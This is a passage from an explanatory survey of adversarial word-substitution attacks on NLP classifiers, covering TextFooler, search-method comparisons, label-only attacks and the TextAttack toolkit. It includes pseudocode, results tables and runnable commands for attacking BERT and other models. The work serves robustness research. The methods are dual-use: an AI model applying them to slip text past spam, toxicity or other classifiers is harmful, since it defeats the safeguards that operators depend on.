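| delightful | 0.30 | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 |
| but | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| cast | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| thin | 0.96 | −0.06 |

Deleting "the" or "is" makes no difference. TextFooler then skips stop words, common function words such as "the" and "but", because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. The first word to replace is "delightful", and the next is "cast".

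TextFooler looks for substitutes among the word's neighbours in a set of embeddings. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "good" can end up near "bad". TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It takes up to 50 of the nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.)

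Suppose this gives "delight", "tasty", "charming", "pleasing" and "agreeable". The part-of-speech filter removes "delight", which is a noun. A second filter compares the altered sentence with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and removes "tasty". TextFooler tries the other three in the review and gets positive scores of 0.88 for "charming", 0.71 for "pleasing" and 0.58 for "agreeable". None of them changes the label, so it keeps "agreeable", which lowered the score the most, and moves on to "cast".

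Two substitutes for "cast" pass the filters. With "agreeable" already in place, "troupe" lowers the positive score to 0.41 and "ensemble" lowers it to 0.47, and either makes the prediction negative. Because both texts succeed, TextFooler now picks the one most similar to the original instead of the one with the lowest score, and stops. We can suppose it picks the text with "ensemble". The result is "The plot is thin but the ensemble is agreeable", which still praises the actors, but more faintly. The attack used 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and five for the substitutes.

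The whole procedure is:

```
adv ← X
rank the words of X by I(w) and drop the stop words
for each remaining word w, most important first:
    C ← up to 50 nearest neighbours of w with cosine similarity ≥ 0.7
    keep those in C with the same part of speech as w
    keep those in C that leave the sentence similar enough to X
    query the victim model on adv with w replaced by each c in C
    if any replacement changes the label:
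        return the successful text most similar to X
    if any replacement lowers the score for the correct label:
        put the one that lowers it most into adv
report failure
```

The original paper's prose describes comparing each candidate sentence with the original text, as here, but its pseudocode compares the candidate with the partly altered text. Under the pseudocode's rule, several small changes could each pass the filter but add up to a large change in meaning.

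TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0 to 11.5 percent, using an average of 166 queries per text. IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, took an average of 1,134 queries. Jin and colleagues then tested whether the ranking was necessary by choosing words at random and changing the same share of them. This was much less effective, leaving BERT with an accuracy of 68.3 percent on MR, compared with 11.5 percent under the ranked attack, and 80.8 percent on AG News, compared with 12.5 percent.

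### Other sources of substitutes

PWWS, another word-level attack, takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. WordNet's synonyms are more reliable than neighbours in an embedding space, but there are fewer of them. Zang and colleagues point out that WordNet has no synonyms for many proper nouns and only a handful for most other words.

BAE and BERT-Attack take their replacement words from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words. The model can suggest words for any position, and they usually fit the sentence, but they may not mean the same as the original word. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer called a film "powerful" and BAE changed the word to "short". The edited sentence is still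 grammatical, but it no longer praises the film.

Zang and colleagues wanted more candidates than WordNet provides, without the unrelated words that a language model can introduce. They used HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using a set of about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. This rule also covers proper nouns. However, it doesn't check that the matching sense is the one the writer intended, so it can pick a synonym for the wrong meaning.

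DeepWordBug misspells the important words, so it needs no dictionary. This works well against a classifier with a fixed list of words, which treats an unfamiliar spelling as an unknown token. The typo then affects the classifier much as deleting the word would, but a reader can usually still recognize the word.

### Ways of searching the combinations

TextFooler's search is greedy, meaning that at each step it makes the best available change and never undoes it. It also ranks the words once at the start and works through them in that order, which saves queries but may miss a better combination. A plain greedy search without this ranking tries every substitute at every remaining position at each step and keeps the single best change. A beam search, which HotFlip also used, does the same but keeps several of the best texts at each step instead of one.

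A genetic algorithm works on a population of altered texts. The version that Yoo and colleagues tested, based on a 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues, uses 60 texts and runs for at most 20 rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks pairs of parent texts, favouring those that have lowered the correct label's score. It builds a child by taking each word from one parent or the other, then replaces a random word with its most damaging substitute. Two texts with different useful changes can therefore produce a child that has both.

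Particle swarm optimisation, the method of Zang and colleagues, also keeps 60 texts for up to 20 rounds. It records the best version that each text has reached so far and the best in the whole swarm, and moves each text towards both by copying some of their words. The probability of moving towards the text's own best version starts at 0.8 and falls towards 0.2, while the probability of moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 towards 0.8. The texts therefore explore separately at first and converge later. The algorithm also makes random substitutions, with probability

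max(0, 1 − 2E/W)

where E is the number of words that already differ from the original. These stop once half the words have changed.

The table shows how the number of queries grows with text length, using formulas from Yoo and colleagues. The last column applies them to a text of 20 words with 10 substitutes per word, in the worst case, where the attack never succeeds and so never stops early.

| Search | Queries grow with | Worst case |
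|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | W × T | 220 |
| Greedy over all positions | W² × T | 2,100 |
| Beam search, 8 texts kept | 8 × W² × T | about 15,000 |
| Genetic, 60 texts, 20 rounds | 60 × 20 × T | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm, 60 texts, 20 rounds | 60 × 20 × W × T | 240,000 |

Like TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug rank the words and work through them greedily, but their rankings differ. To rank the words, DeepWordBug replaces each one with an unknown token instead of deleting it. PWWS multiplies the change in score from this replacement by the largest gain that any substitute for the word achieves, so it has to try every substitute for every word before it starts editing.

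### Yoo and colleagues compare the searches

By 2020 many papers had reported a better search method, but Yoo and colleagues found that they often changed the permitted substitutes or the filters at the same time. For example, Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with an attack by Alzantot and colleagues that used different filters. A looser filter leaves more texts to choose from, so it raises the success rate even if the search is no better.

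To separate the two effects, Yoo and colleagues ran every search method with the same substitutes and filters. They used three sources of substitutes (counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet and WordNet). With each source, they attacked BERT and an LSTM on MR and on the much longer Yelp reviews, and BERT alone on SNLI, which made 15 comparisons. The table gives the results for BERT with WordNet substitutes, with query counts averaged over successful attacks.

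| Search | Success, Yelp | Queries, Yelp | Success, MR | Queries, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | 58.2% | 395 | 58.2% | 71 |
| Greedy over all positions | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, 8 texts kept | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
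| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Beam search and particle swarm had the highest success rates overall. Particle swarm's success rate was higher by an average of only 1.2 percent, and it needed about six times as many queries. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues also questioned the value of PWWS's ranking, which used more queries than a plain greedy search in 8 of 15 comparisons and had a lower success rate on average.

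They recommend greedy search with word importance ranking when texts are long or time is short, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise. The MR figures show that beam search is practical for a text of a sentence or two. Beam search also changed the fewest words. With embedding neighbours on Yelp, successful beam searches changed 3.2 percent of the words, compared with 6.9 percent for the ranking by deletion.

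The random order did almost as well as the ranking in this table, which seems to contradict Jin and colleagues. However, Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through the whole text. An attack that starts with unimportant words can still reach the important ones later, but by then it has made more changes. The ranking helped more with HowNet substitutes, where it raised the success rate on Yelp from 72.3 to 91.9 percent. A likely reason is that the similarity filter limits how much the text can differ from the original, and each unnecessary change uses up part of that limit.

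The choice of substitutes affected the success rate more than the choice of search method. On Yelp, the same ranked greedy search succeeded on 33.7 percent of texts with embedding neighbours, 54.3 percent with WordNet and 91.9 percent with HowNet. With the same substitutes, the gap between the best and worst search methods on Yelp was at most 25 points, although it reached 34 points for BERT on MR with HowNet substitutes. Two success rates are therefore comparable only if the attacks were allowed the same substitutes.

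### The case that search hardly matters

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, tried to improve the search but concluded that there was little room for improvement. They adapted a method that works well on images, which estimates the gradient from differences in the victim model's scores. Their version, DiscreteZOO, makes this estimate by trying a few neighbours of a word, then moves in the most promising direction to the nearest real word. They compared it with the methods of Yoo and colleagues and with some deliberately crude ones.

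The random baseline visits the words in random order, tries one randomly chosen neighbour for each and keeps it if the score improves. The "farthest" baseline always tries the least similar neighbour permitted. A third version, repeated random sampling, goes through the text again and again until the label changes or it reaches a limit. Berger and colleagues ran everything both with strict filters and with no filters except that substitutes had to be among the 50 nearest neighbours. These are the results for BERT on MR:

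| Search | Success, strict filters | Queries | Success, no filters | Queries | Words changed, no filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy over all positions | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 30 | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% | 33 | 97.9% | 119 | 17.8% |
| Random | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Farthest | 12.3% | 5 | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
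| Repeated random sampling | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |

With strict filters, a random choice succeeded more than half as often as a full greedy search and used a seventh of the queries. One filter required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one. Berger and colleagues found that this left an average of 0.72 neighbours for each of the 65,713 words in the embedding space. Most words had none, and the rest had 2.63 on average. If the words of a twenty-word review were typical, only five or six would have a substitute, leaving roughly a thousand possible texts instead of 6.7 × 10^20. The other filters reduce the number further, so an elaborate search has few texts to explore.

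Berger and colleagues concluded that the usual benchmarks are too easy and their filters too strict for meaningful research on search methods. Without filters, almost any method can break BERT when it can choose among 50 neighbours, which supports the first point. But the crude methods changed far more of the text. Repeated random sampling changed 37.5 percent of the words, compared with 9.2 percent for greedy search, and a review with over a third of its words replaced by unfiltered neighbours may well no longer mean the same thing. A good search is therefore still useful for finding small changes. Berger and colleagues also tested only embedding neighbours, on MR and SNLI. Yoo and colleagues had earlier found a wide gap between random order and the better methods in the larger HowNet space on Yelp, even with filters.

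### GAversary, a recent genetic attack

In 2026, Singh and colleagues introduced GAversary, a genetic attack that they built within TextAttack. It stores each member of the population as a list of changes, such as "replace word 2 with 'apples'", and begins with up to five random changes per text. It selects parents and produces children much as the earlier genetic attack does, but it has a new way of choosing substitutes. It hides the word to be replaced, estimates an embedding for the gap from up to four words on either side, and takes the words closest to that estimate rather than the neighbours of the original word. It then keeps the one that moves the prediction furthest towards the wrong label.

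They compared it with BAE and with A2T, a fast attack that ranks words by gradient. The table shows the results for BERT on MR, where accuracy before the attack was 84.2 percent.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

GAversary clearly did the most damage, but the comparison has the flaw that Yoo and colleagues described. GAversary doesn't filter by part of speech or sentence similarity, so it searches a different and less restricted space. Nobody can tell how much the genetic algorithm contributed without a run in which all three attacks use the same substitutes and filters.

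GAversary also seems no stronger than TextFooler, which Singh and colleagues did not include in their experiments. In 2019, Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to reduce BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5 percent, changing fewer words (16.7 percent) than GAversary and using only slightly more queries. The gap is much wider on AG News, where BERT's accuracy was 73.2 percent after GAversary and 12.5 percent after TextFooler, although TextFooler changed 22.0 percent of the words and GAversary 12.3 percent. These comparisons are rough because the two groups attacked different copies of BERT. GAversary would also be difficult to replicate from the paper alone, because the paper gives the population size as 60 in the description and 20 in the list of settings.

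### Finding the important words with fewer queries

Ranking the words in a long text takes many queries. For a 200-word review, the attack has to test 200 deletions before it can try its first substitute. BinarySelect instead tests the deletion of each half of the text, picks the half whose removal lowers the score more, and repeats the process within that half until one word is left. It takes about 16 queries to find one word among 200, but it can miss an important word in a half that it discards.

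*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its Hybrid Select algorithm splits the text into N parts, keeps the most influential part and splits it again. Once a part is shorter than a threshold, usually 10 percent of the original text, the algorithm switches to deleting single words. With N = 3 and 200 words, three rounds of splitting leave seven or eight words, so the algorithm finds the first word to edit after about 17 queries. Another version splits the text into sentences first, and splits a sentence further only if it is longer than the threshold. A third, Dynamic Select, uses a separate set of texts to learn which N works best for each range of text lengths.

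The overall savings are smaller than this suggests, because the attack must select again for each further word and still has to try substitutes. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB:

| Selection method | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 99% | 425 | 7% |
| BinarySelect | 98% | 484 | 9% |
| Sentence-level Hybrid, N = 3 | 98% | 362 | 9% |

Belde and colleagues report savings of up to 25.82 percent over BinarySelect, and illustrate this with a fall from 484 to 362 queries. BinarySelect itself used more queries than word-by-word selection, the method it was meant to improve on. Compared with word-by-word selection, the new method saved 15 percent. All the counts are averages over successful attacks, so they leave out the queries spent on texts that the attack failed to change.

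The gains also varied between victim models. On IMDB, the sentence-level version with N = 6 cut the average number of queries against GPT-2 from 593 to 428 and raised the success rate from 90 to 98 percent. For Llama 3, no sentence-level version used fewer queries than the word-by-word method. The comparison is a fair test of selection because every method used the same WordNet substitutes. A 15 percent reduction in queries is useful to a developer who wants to attack thousands of long texts, but it does not change what is feasible.

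### Attacks that see only the final label

All these searches rely on scores. If a victim model returns only a label, deleting "plot" or "cast" from the example review gives "positive" each time, so the attacker can't tell which word matters more. Label-only attacks, also called hard-label or decision-based attacks, therefore start by replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes, however clumsy the result. They then repair the text while keeping the wrong label.

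Suppose random replacement produces "The storyline is skinny but the troupe is agreeable", which the classifier labels negative. The attack replaces "skinny" with the original word, "thin", and queries again. If the label is still negative, it keeps "thin". If restoring "delightful" makes the label positive again, it puts "agreeable" back and tries another synonym. Each query shows whether the label is still negative, and each change the attack keeps brings the text closer to the original.

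*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier attacks made the repairs. HLA uses a genetic algorithm, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate a gradient in an embedding space, and HQA-Attack predicts a promising direction for each word in turn. Guo and colleagues argue that most of these methods settle one position at a time and don't revisit it, which can rule out good combinations early.

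Their own attack, LBA, can return to any position that the first stage changed. It borrows from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a statistical method for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. In each step, it picks one of those positions at random, proposes a random synonym and calculates an acceptance rate for the new text x′ relative to the current text x*:

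α = min( 1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)] )

π(x) = A(x) · Q(x) estimates how promising a text is. Q measures the text's quality by its fluency and its similarity to the original. A measures how often changes at the chosen position have appeared in the adversarial examples found so far. It is a softmax of these counts, so a position with two more appearances than another has an A value e² ≈ 7.4 times as high. The g terms are transition probabilities, which LBA calculates from sentence similarity.

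LBA then draws a random number and accepts the proposal if α is larger. It queries the victim model only for accepted proposals, so it can discard unpromising texts without using a query. Because the draw is random, LBA occasionally accepts a worse text, which helps the search escape from a dead end. When a query confirms a new adversarial example, LBA also tries to restore more of the original words.

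Guo and colleagues tested the attacks on 500 texts per dataset with three query budgets, which included the queries for the first stage. The table shows the results against BERT with the smallest budget. All the label-only attacks have the same success rate because they share the first stage and differ only in their repairs.

| Dataset | Query budget | Success, label-only attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, TextHoaxer | Success, TextFooler |
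|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 13.7% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 40.3% |

TextHoaxer was the closest competitor on this measure. Larger budgets narrowed the gap on short texts. With 150 queries on MR, LBA changed 12.1 percent of the words and HQA-Attack 14.4 percent. The gap remained wide on IMDB even with 1,000 queries, where LBA changed 3.7 percent of the words and TextHoaxer 8.8 percent.

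TextFooler succeeded much less often, even though it has access to the scores. It uses many of its queries on ranking (about 215 of the 400 for an average IMDB review), and its filters reject many substitutes. Random replacement can change the label quickly because it starts with a cruder text. With 150 queries on MR, TextFooler's success rate rose to 73.2 percent, still below the 94.6 percent for the label-only attacks. Hiding the scores therefore doesn't make a service safe from attack, even when it limits each user to a few dozen queries per text.

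The evidence that LBA produces better texts warrants more caution than the evidence that label-only attacks succeed. In the main comparison, Guo and colleagues judge LBA by the share of words changed, sentence similarity, grammatical errors and fluency. LBA includes all four measures in Q, so it directly optimises them.

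## How TextAttack is built

TextFooler ranks the words of a text and works through them greedily, as DeepWordBug does, though the two make different kinds of edits. It takes its substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, as does the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which uses a different search method. Morris and colleagues built TextAttack around the parts that such attacks share. They claim that any attack on a language-processing model consists of a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. A researcher with a new idea for one component can take the other three from the toolkit.

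### The four components

The table gives the inputs and outputs of each component.

| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | A text | A score for how close the text is to the attack's aim, and whether it has succeeded |
| Transformation | A text | A list of altered texts |
| Constraint | The current text and a list of altered texts | Yes or no for each altered text |
| Search method | The goal function's result for the original text | The goal function's result for the final text |

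The goal function queries the victim model and scores each candidate. In an untargeted attack, this score rises as the model's score for the correct label falls. In a targeted attack, it rises with the model's score for the chosen wrong label. The search method uses the goal function's score to compare candidates when none has succeeded yet.

A transformation generates every change it can, and the constraints then filter out the bad ones. Most transformations use no information about the victim model, but HotFlip's uses the model's gradients to choose words. The components are therefore not fully interchangeable, and TextAttack includes functions that check whether a model is compatible with a gradient-based word swap or a given goal function.

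### One text through the loop

TextAttack's documentation includes an example attack on a BERT sentiment classifier, run on the sentence "I really enjoyed the new movie that came out last month." The transformation replaces a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The constraints forbid changing stop words or changing the same word twice, and they require a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one. The search is greedy and ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's score. The steps below illustrate the attack with invented scores and substitutes.

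1. TextAttack stores the sentence, and the goal function sends it to the classifier, which gives a positive score of 0.98. If the classifier had wrongly answered negative, the attack would have stopped here.
2. The search method gets a list of the words it may change. The list leaves out stop words such as "I" and "the".
3. The search method deletes each listed word in turn, and the goal function scores the results. Deleting "enjoyed" lowers the positive score the most.
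4. The transformation generates up to 50 sentences with a substitute for "enjoyed". The similarity constraint rejects all but "liked" and "relished".
5. The goal function scores these two sentences. If one of them makes the classifier answer negative, the search ends. If not, the search method keeps the more damaging one and moves on to the next word.
6. When the attack succeeds or runs out of words, TextAttack returns a result object, which holds the goal function's results for the original text and the final one.

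TextAttack gives the search method one function that returns only the candidates that passed the constraints, and another that scores them. The search method doesn't handle the transformation or the constraints directly, so any search method that uses these two functions can run with a different source of substitutes or set of filters. This made it easy for Yoo and colleagues to compare search methods while keeping everything else the same.

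### Constraints before and after a change

Some constraints apply before the transformation and limit which words it can change. They can protect stop words, words the attack has already changed, short words, and all words after a certain position. For tasks with two input texts, they can protect one of the texts. TextFooler's recipe for SNLI, for example, protects the premise and changes only the hypothesis.

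Applying these constraints early saves queries. In the earlier TextFooler example, "The plot is thin but the cast is delightful", the attack used nine of its 15 queries to test deletions, although five of the nine words were stop words that it could not replace. Testing only the other four words would reduce the total to ten queries. According to TextAttack's *Releases*, version 0.3.7 made the ranked greedy search more efficient with such constraints. Query counts for the same recipe may therefore differ between versions.

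The other constraints check the altered texts. Morris and colleagues sort them into three groups:

- Overlap constraints limit how much of the text changes, for example by capping the share of altered words or the number of character edits.
- Grammar constraints require the new word to have the same part of speech, count the errors that a grammar checker finds, or use a language model to reject words that do not fit the context.
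- Meaning constraints set a minimum similarity between the old and new words, or between the vectors that a sentence encoder produces for the two texts.

One constraint is rarely enough, as an example on TextAttack's package page shows. The toolkit can also use transformations and constraints without a victim model to create extra training data, and one recipe for this replaces words with embedding neighbours that have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It changed "it's a mystery how the movie could be released in this condition" to "it's a enigma how the film wo be releases in this condition". A part-of-speech check would probably have stopped "releases", but catching "a enigma" would take a grammar checker, because "enigma" is a noun like "mystery".

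A constraint's settings can matter as much as whether it is used at all. A constraint can compare each new text with either the original or the latest altered version. In the TextFooler recipe that Morris and colleagues printed in 2020, the sentence-similarity filter uses the latest version, as it does in Jin and colleagues' pseudocode. The filter also compares a window of 15 words and skips shorter texts. "Perfect performance by the actor" has five words, so under these settings only the word-similarity and part-of-speech filters would have applied to "Spotless".

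### Recipes made from the same parts

An attack recipe is a published attack written as a choice for each of the four components. The table shows four recipes with their 2020 settings. All four also don't allow changes to stop words or to words already changed.

| Recipe | Goal | Transformation | Other constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Untargeted | 50 embedding neighbours | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, ranked |
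| Alzantot and colleagues | Untargeted | 8 embedding neighbours | At most 20% of words changed, word similarity, language model | Genetic |
| DeepWordBug | Untargeted or targeted | Character edits | At most 30 character edits | Greedy, ranked |
| HotFlip, word version | Untargeted | Words chosen by gradient | At most 2 words changed, word similarity, part of speech | Beam, 10 texts kept |

Laying out attacks this way reveals differences that success rates would hide. HotFlip can change at most two words, while DeepWordBug can make up to 30 character edits, enough to change a letter in every word of a twenty-word review. A higher success rate for DeepWordBug would therefore be weak evidence that its search is better.

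Morris and colleagues illustrate the design by turning TextFooler into an attack on a translation model. The search method, transformation and constraints stay the same, and only the goal function changes. In code, with `translator` standing for the translation model:

```python
goal_function = textattack.goal_functions.NonOverlappingOutput(translator)
attack = textattack.Attack(goal_function, constraints, transformation, search_method)
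```

Under the new goal, the attack succeeds when the new translation shares no words with the old one. This is easy to program, but success means something different for translation than for classification. If the attack changes "delightful" to "agreeable", the correct label of a review stays the same, but its correct translation may change. A goal function that accepted any difference could therefore count a correct translation as a successful attack. Requiring every word to change makes a real error more likely but does not prove one.

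With another goal function, the attack tries to minimise BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference. For this goal, TextAttack compares the model's output with a correct reference translation, whereas the attack on every word compares it with the model's own earlier output. Users have to supply the right text for each goal, or the goal will measure something else.

Adapting an attack to another language can take an equally small change. In a companion paper about the toolkit's design, Morris and colleagues attack CamemBERT, a French model, with a version of PWWS that replaces the English WordNet with a French one. The goal function can also reverse the usual aim of changing the predicted label. The input-reduction recipe deletes as many words as it can while keeping the label the same, which can reveal that a classifier is confident about a text that no longer makes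 sense.

TextAttack does not currently support every kind of attack. Its attack object works on one text at a time, but the search for a universal trigger has to score each candidate on a whole batch of texts. None of the toolkit's listed recipes searches for a universal trigger. A developer could reuse some of the components to build such a search, but would have to write a different loop around them.

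### Keeping the original text

A classifier splits a text into tokens before processing it. Many earlier attack programs kept only the tokens and edited those, which caused problems with capital letters and word boundaries. Morris and colleagues describe an attack that replaced a piece of "aren't" with a complete word and produced "aren'too". If the classifier then makes a mistake, the cause may be the garbled word rather than the intended substitution.

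TextAttack stores each input in an object called AttackedText, which keeps the original string and its division into words. When an attack replaces, adds or deletes a word, the object preserves the punctuation and capitalisation around it. It also handles part-of-speech tagging and sentence splitting, so that all components use the same methods. An early version of the TextBugger recipe needed a fix because the default method of dividing text into words did not work with homoglyphs, characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes.

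For tasks with more than one text, AttackedText keeps the parts in order with their labels, such as "premise" and "hypothesis". It joins them into a single string for the transformations and constraints, then separates them for the model, so transformations written for one text also work on pairs. However, a similarity filter that compares two joined strings may be too lenient, because the unchanged premise makes them more alike.

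Joining the texts may also explain a difference in TextFooler's reported results on SNLI. Jin and colleagues reported that it changed 18.5 percent of the words, but Morris and colleagues got 7.2 percent. If TextAttack counts the words of the premise as well as those of the hypothesis, the same number of edits would be a much smaller share of the total.

### Caching

A search often tries the same text more than once, especially if it works with a population of texts. TextAttack therefore stores the victim model's output for each text and whether the text passed the constraints. This caching made the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues five times faster.

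Morris and colleagues later measured how often the stored outputs helped when they attacked BERT on 100 texts from SST-2. The genetic attack made an average of 1,029 queries per text, of which the cache answered 736 and the classifier 293. Particle swarm optimisation made an average of 3,745, of which the cache answered 3,080 and the classifier 665. Caching therefore reduced the genetic attack's model runs by a factor of about three and a half. This is less than the fivefold gain, so stored constraint checks probably account for part of it. That would make sense because the recipe uses a very slow language model as a constraint.

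These query counts include repeated queries, so an attacker who saved earlier outputs would need far fewer calls to a real service than the counts suggest, at least for these two searches. Caching assumes that the victim model always returns the same output for the same text, which may not be true of a model with random elements.

### The model wrapper

Developers build classifiers with many software libraries, and the models require different kinds of input. Morris and colleagues first tried to handle this automatically. A user supplied a model and a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and TextAttack chose an input format based on the dataset's format and the model's type. If the model raised an error, TextAttack tried another format.

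Morris and colleagues call this approach "magic" and say that it worked but was ugly. Some TensorFlow models took plain strings and had no tokenizer, and some scikit-learn models expected a table of data. Each case needed its own workaround, and there was no sign that new cases would stop appearing.

They replaced the detection code with a model wrapper, a small piece of code around the model that takes a list of texts and returns a list of predictions. For a classifier, each prediction is a list of label scores. TextAttack comes with wrappers for several common libraries, and a user can write one for anything else:

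```python
class MyWrapper(textattack.models.wrappers.ModelWrapper):
    def __call__(self, texts):
        return [my_classifier(text) for text in texts]
```

Here `my_classifier` can be any function that takes a string and returns a list of scores, including one that calls a service over the internet. It can also include other steps. For example, a company that runs a spell-checker before its spam filter can wrap both and attack them together, which better tests the system that spammers will face. Attacks that use gradients need more than this function, because it returns only scores.

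### Running TextFooler

A user can start an attack from the command line. This command runs TextFooler against a BERT classifier on 100 film reviews from IMDB, and downloads the model and the data if necessary:

```
textattack attack --recipe textfooler \
    --model-from-huggingface textattack/bert-base-uncased-imdb \
    --dataset-from-huggingface imdb --dataset-split test \
    --num-examples 100
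```

The Python version, adapted from TextAttack's *Attacker API Reference*, makes the steps explicit:

```python
import textattack
import transformers

name = "textattack/bert-base-uncased-imdb"
model = transformers.AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(name)
tokenizer = transformers.AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
wrapper = textattack.models.wrappers.HuggingFaceModelWrapper(model, tokenizer)

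attack = textattack.attack_recipes.TextFoolerJin2019.build(wrapper)
dataset = textattack.datasets.HuggingFaceDataset("imdb", split="test")
args = textattack.AttackArgs(num_examples=100)

results = textattack.Attacker(attack, dataset, args).attack_dataset()
```

The `build` function assembles the recipe's four components around the wrapped model and returns an ordinary attack object. A user can vary the recipe by assembling the components by hand, as in the translation example. The `Attacker` object runs the attack on each text in the dataset and can save its progress and write the results to a file.

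Several of TextAttack's defaults affect the results. It attacks only ten texts unless the user sets another number, so each text shifts the accuracy by ten percentage points. It takes texts in dataset order unless the user turns on shuffling, so a dataset sorted by label would give a sample with only one label. It also sets no limit on queries, which suits a developer testing an in-house model but not a study of attacks on a service that charges for each call.

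### Succeeded, failed and skipped

TextAttack sorts the results of an attack on a classifier into three categories:

- A successful attack found a text that passed the constraints and achieved the goal.
- A failed attack ran out of options, or reached the query budget, without achieving the goal.
- A skipped text is one that the victim model already got wrong, so there was no correct answer to attack.

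In the earlier example with 200 texts, TextAttack skipped 43, succeeded on 128 and failed on 29. Both measures of an attack run are calculated from these counts. TextAttack counts an attack as successful if the classifier's label changed and the altered text passed the automatic checks, but nobody has confirmed that a reader would still give the text its original label.

The library also has a "maximized" result category for goals with no natural end point, such as input reduction, where the attack can always try to delete one more word. TextAttack's *Attacker Class* counts these results as successes.

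A skip rate far above the classifier's known error rate is a warning sign that the dataset and the classifier may number their labels differently. If the dataset uses 0 for negative and 1 for positive but the classifier uses the reverse, TextAttack treats the classifier's correct answers as errors and skips them. It then attacks the texts that the classifier got wrong, so the success rate is meaningless even if it looks plausible.

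By default, skipped texts count towards the number the user requested, so a run on 100 texts may attack only 80. With the `attack_n` option, TextAttack replaces each skipped text with another until it has attacked the full number. In interactive mode, the sentence a user types in has no correct label, so TextAttack treats the classifier's prediction as correct. This is fine for a demonstration but doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy.

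### How recipes differ from the published attacks

A recipe named after a published attack is not always identical to it. The TextFooler recipe from 2020 accepts substitutes with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, whereas Jin and colleagues described a minimum of 0.7. The BERT-Attack recipe now considers only 8 candidates for each word instead of the original 48, because using 48 made it too slow. The PWWS recipe leaves out a step that swaps named entities, which requires the whole dataset and its labels in advance. The BAE paper describes four versions of the attack that replace or insert words, but the recipe covers only replacement.

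Corrections to the software have also changed the recipes. Version 0.2.15 fixed an error that made TextAttack report too few queries on average, and another that made the masked language model transformation pick the least probable words first. BAE and BERT-Attack both depend on that transformation, so an affected version would have run them with worse candidates. The same release changed TextBugger's default settings, and version 0.3.7 changed the faster genetic recipe to match its paper.

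Reporting only "TextFooler, run with TextAttack" leaves out some of the information another researcher needs to reproduce the attack. The version number and the printed attack object would supply most of it, since the printout lists every component with its settings. On the package page, Morris and colleagues also advise against comparing recipes with their default settings, because their constraints differ.

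### TextAttack in 2026

The latest release is version 0.3.11, from August 14, 2026. The package page lists 21 recipes, and the documentation describes more for Chinese, French and Spanish. The 2020 paper described 16 attacks and 82 pre-trained models, and the package page still gives both numbers in places.

Two of the 21 recipes were not on the list in 2024. One, LEAP, is a variant of particle swarm optimisation that uses WordNet synonyms. The other, "bad-characters", makes barely visible changes, such as inserting invisible characters or replacing letters with lookalikes. It works with several goal functions, including some for translation, finding names in a text and detecting toxic comments. By default it does not skip texts that already meet its goal, so its counts need separate treatment.

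The toolkit can run attacks in parallel on a computer with several graphics processors (GPUs). It starts a process on each GPU, and each process takes a text from a shared queue, attacks it and returns the result. Attacks on different texts don't depend on each other, so Morris and colleagues expect the speed to rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. An attack on a single text gets no faster. The parallel mode needs at least one GPU, although ordinary runs work without any.

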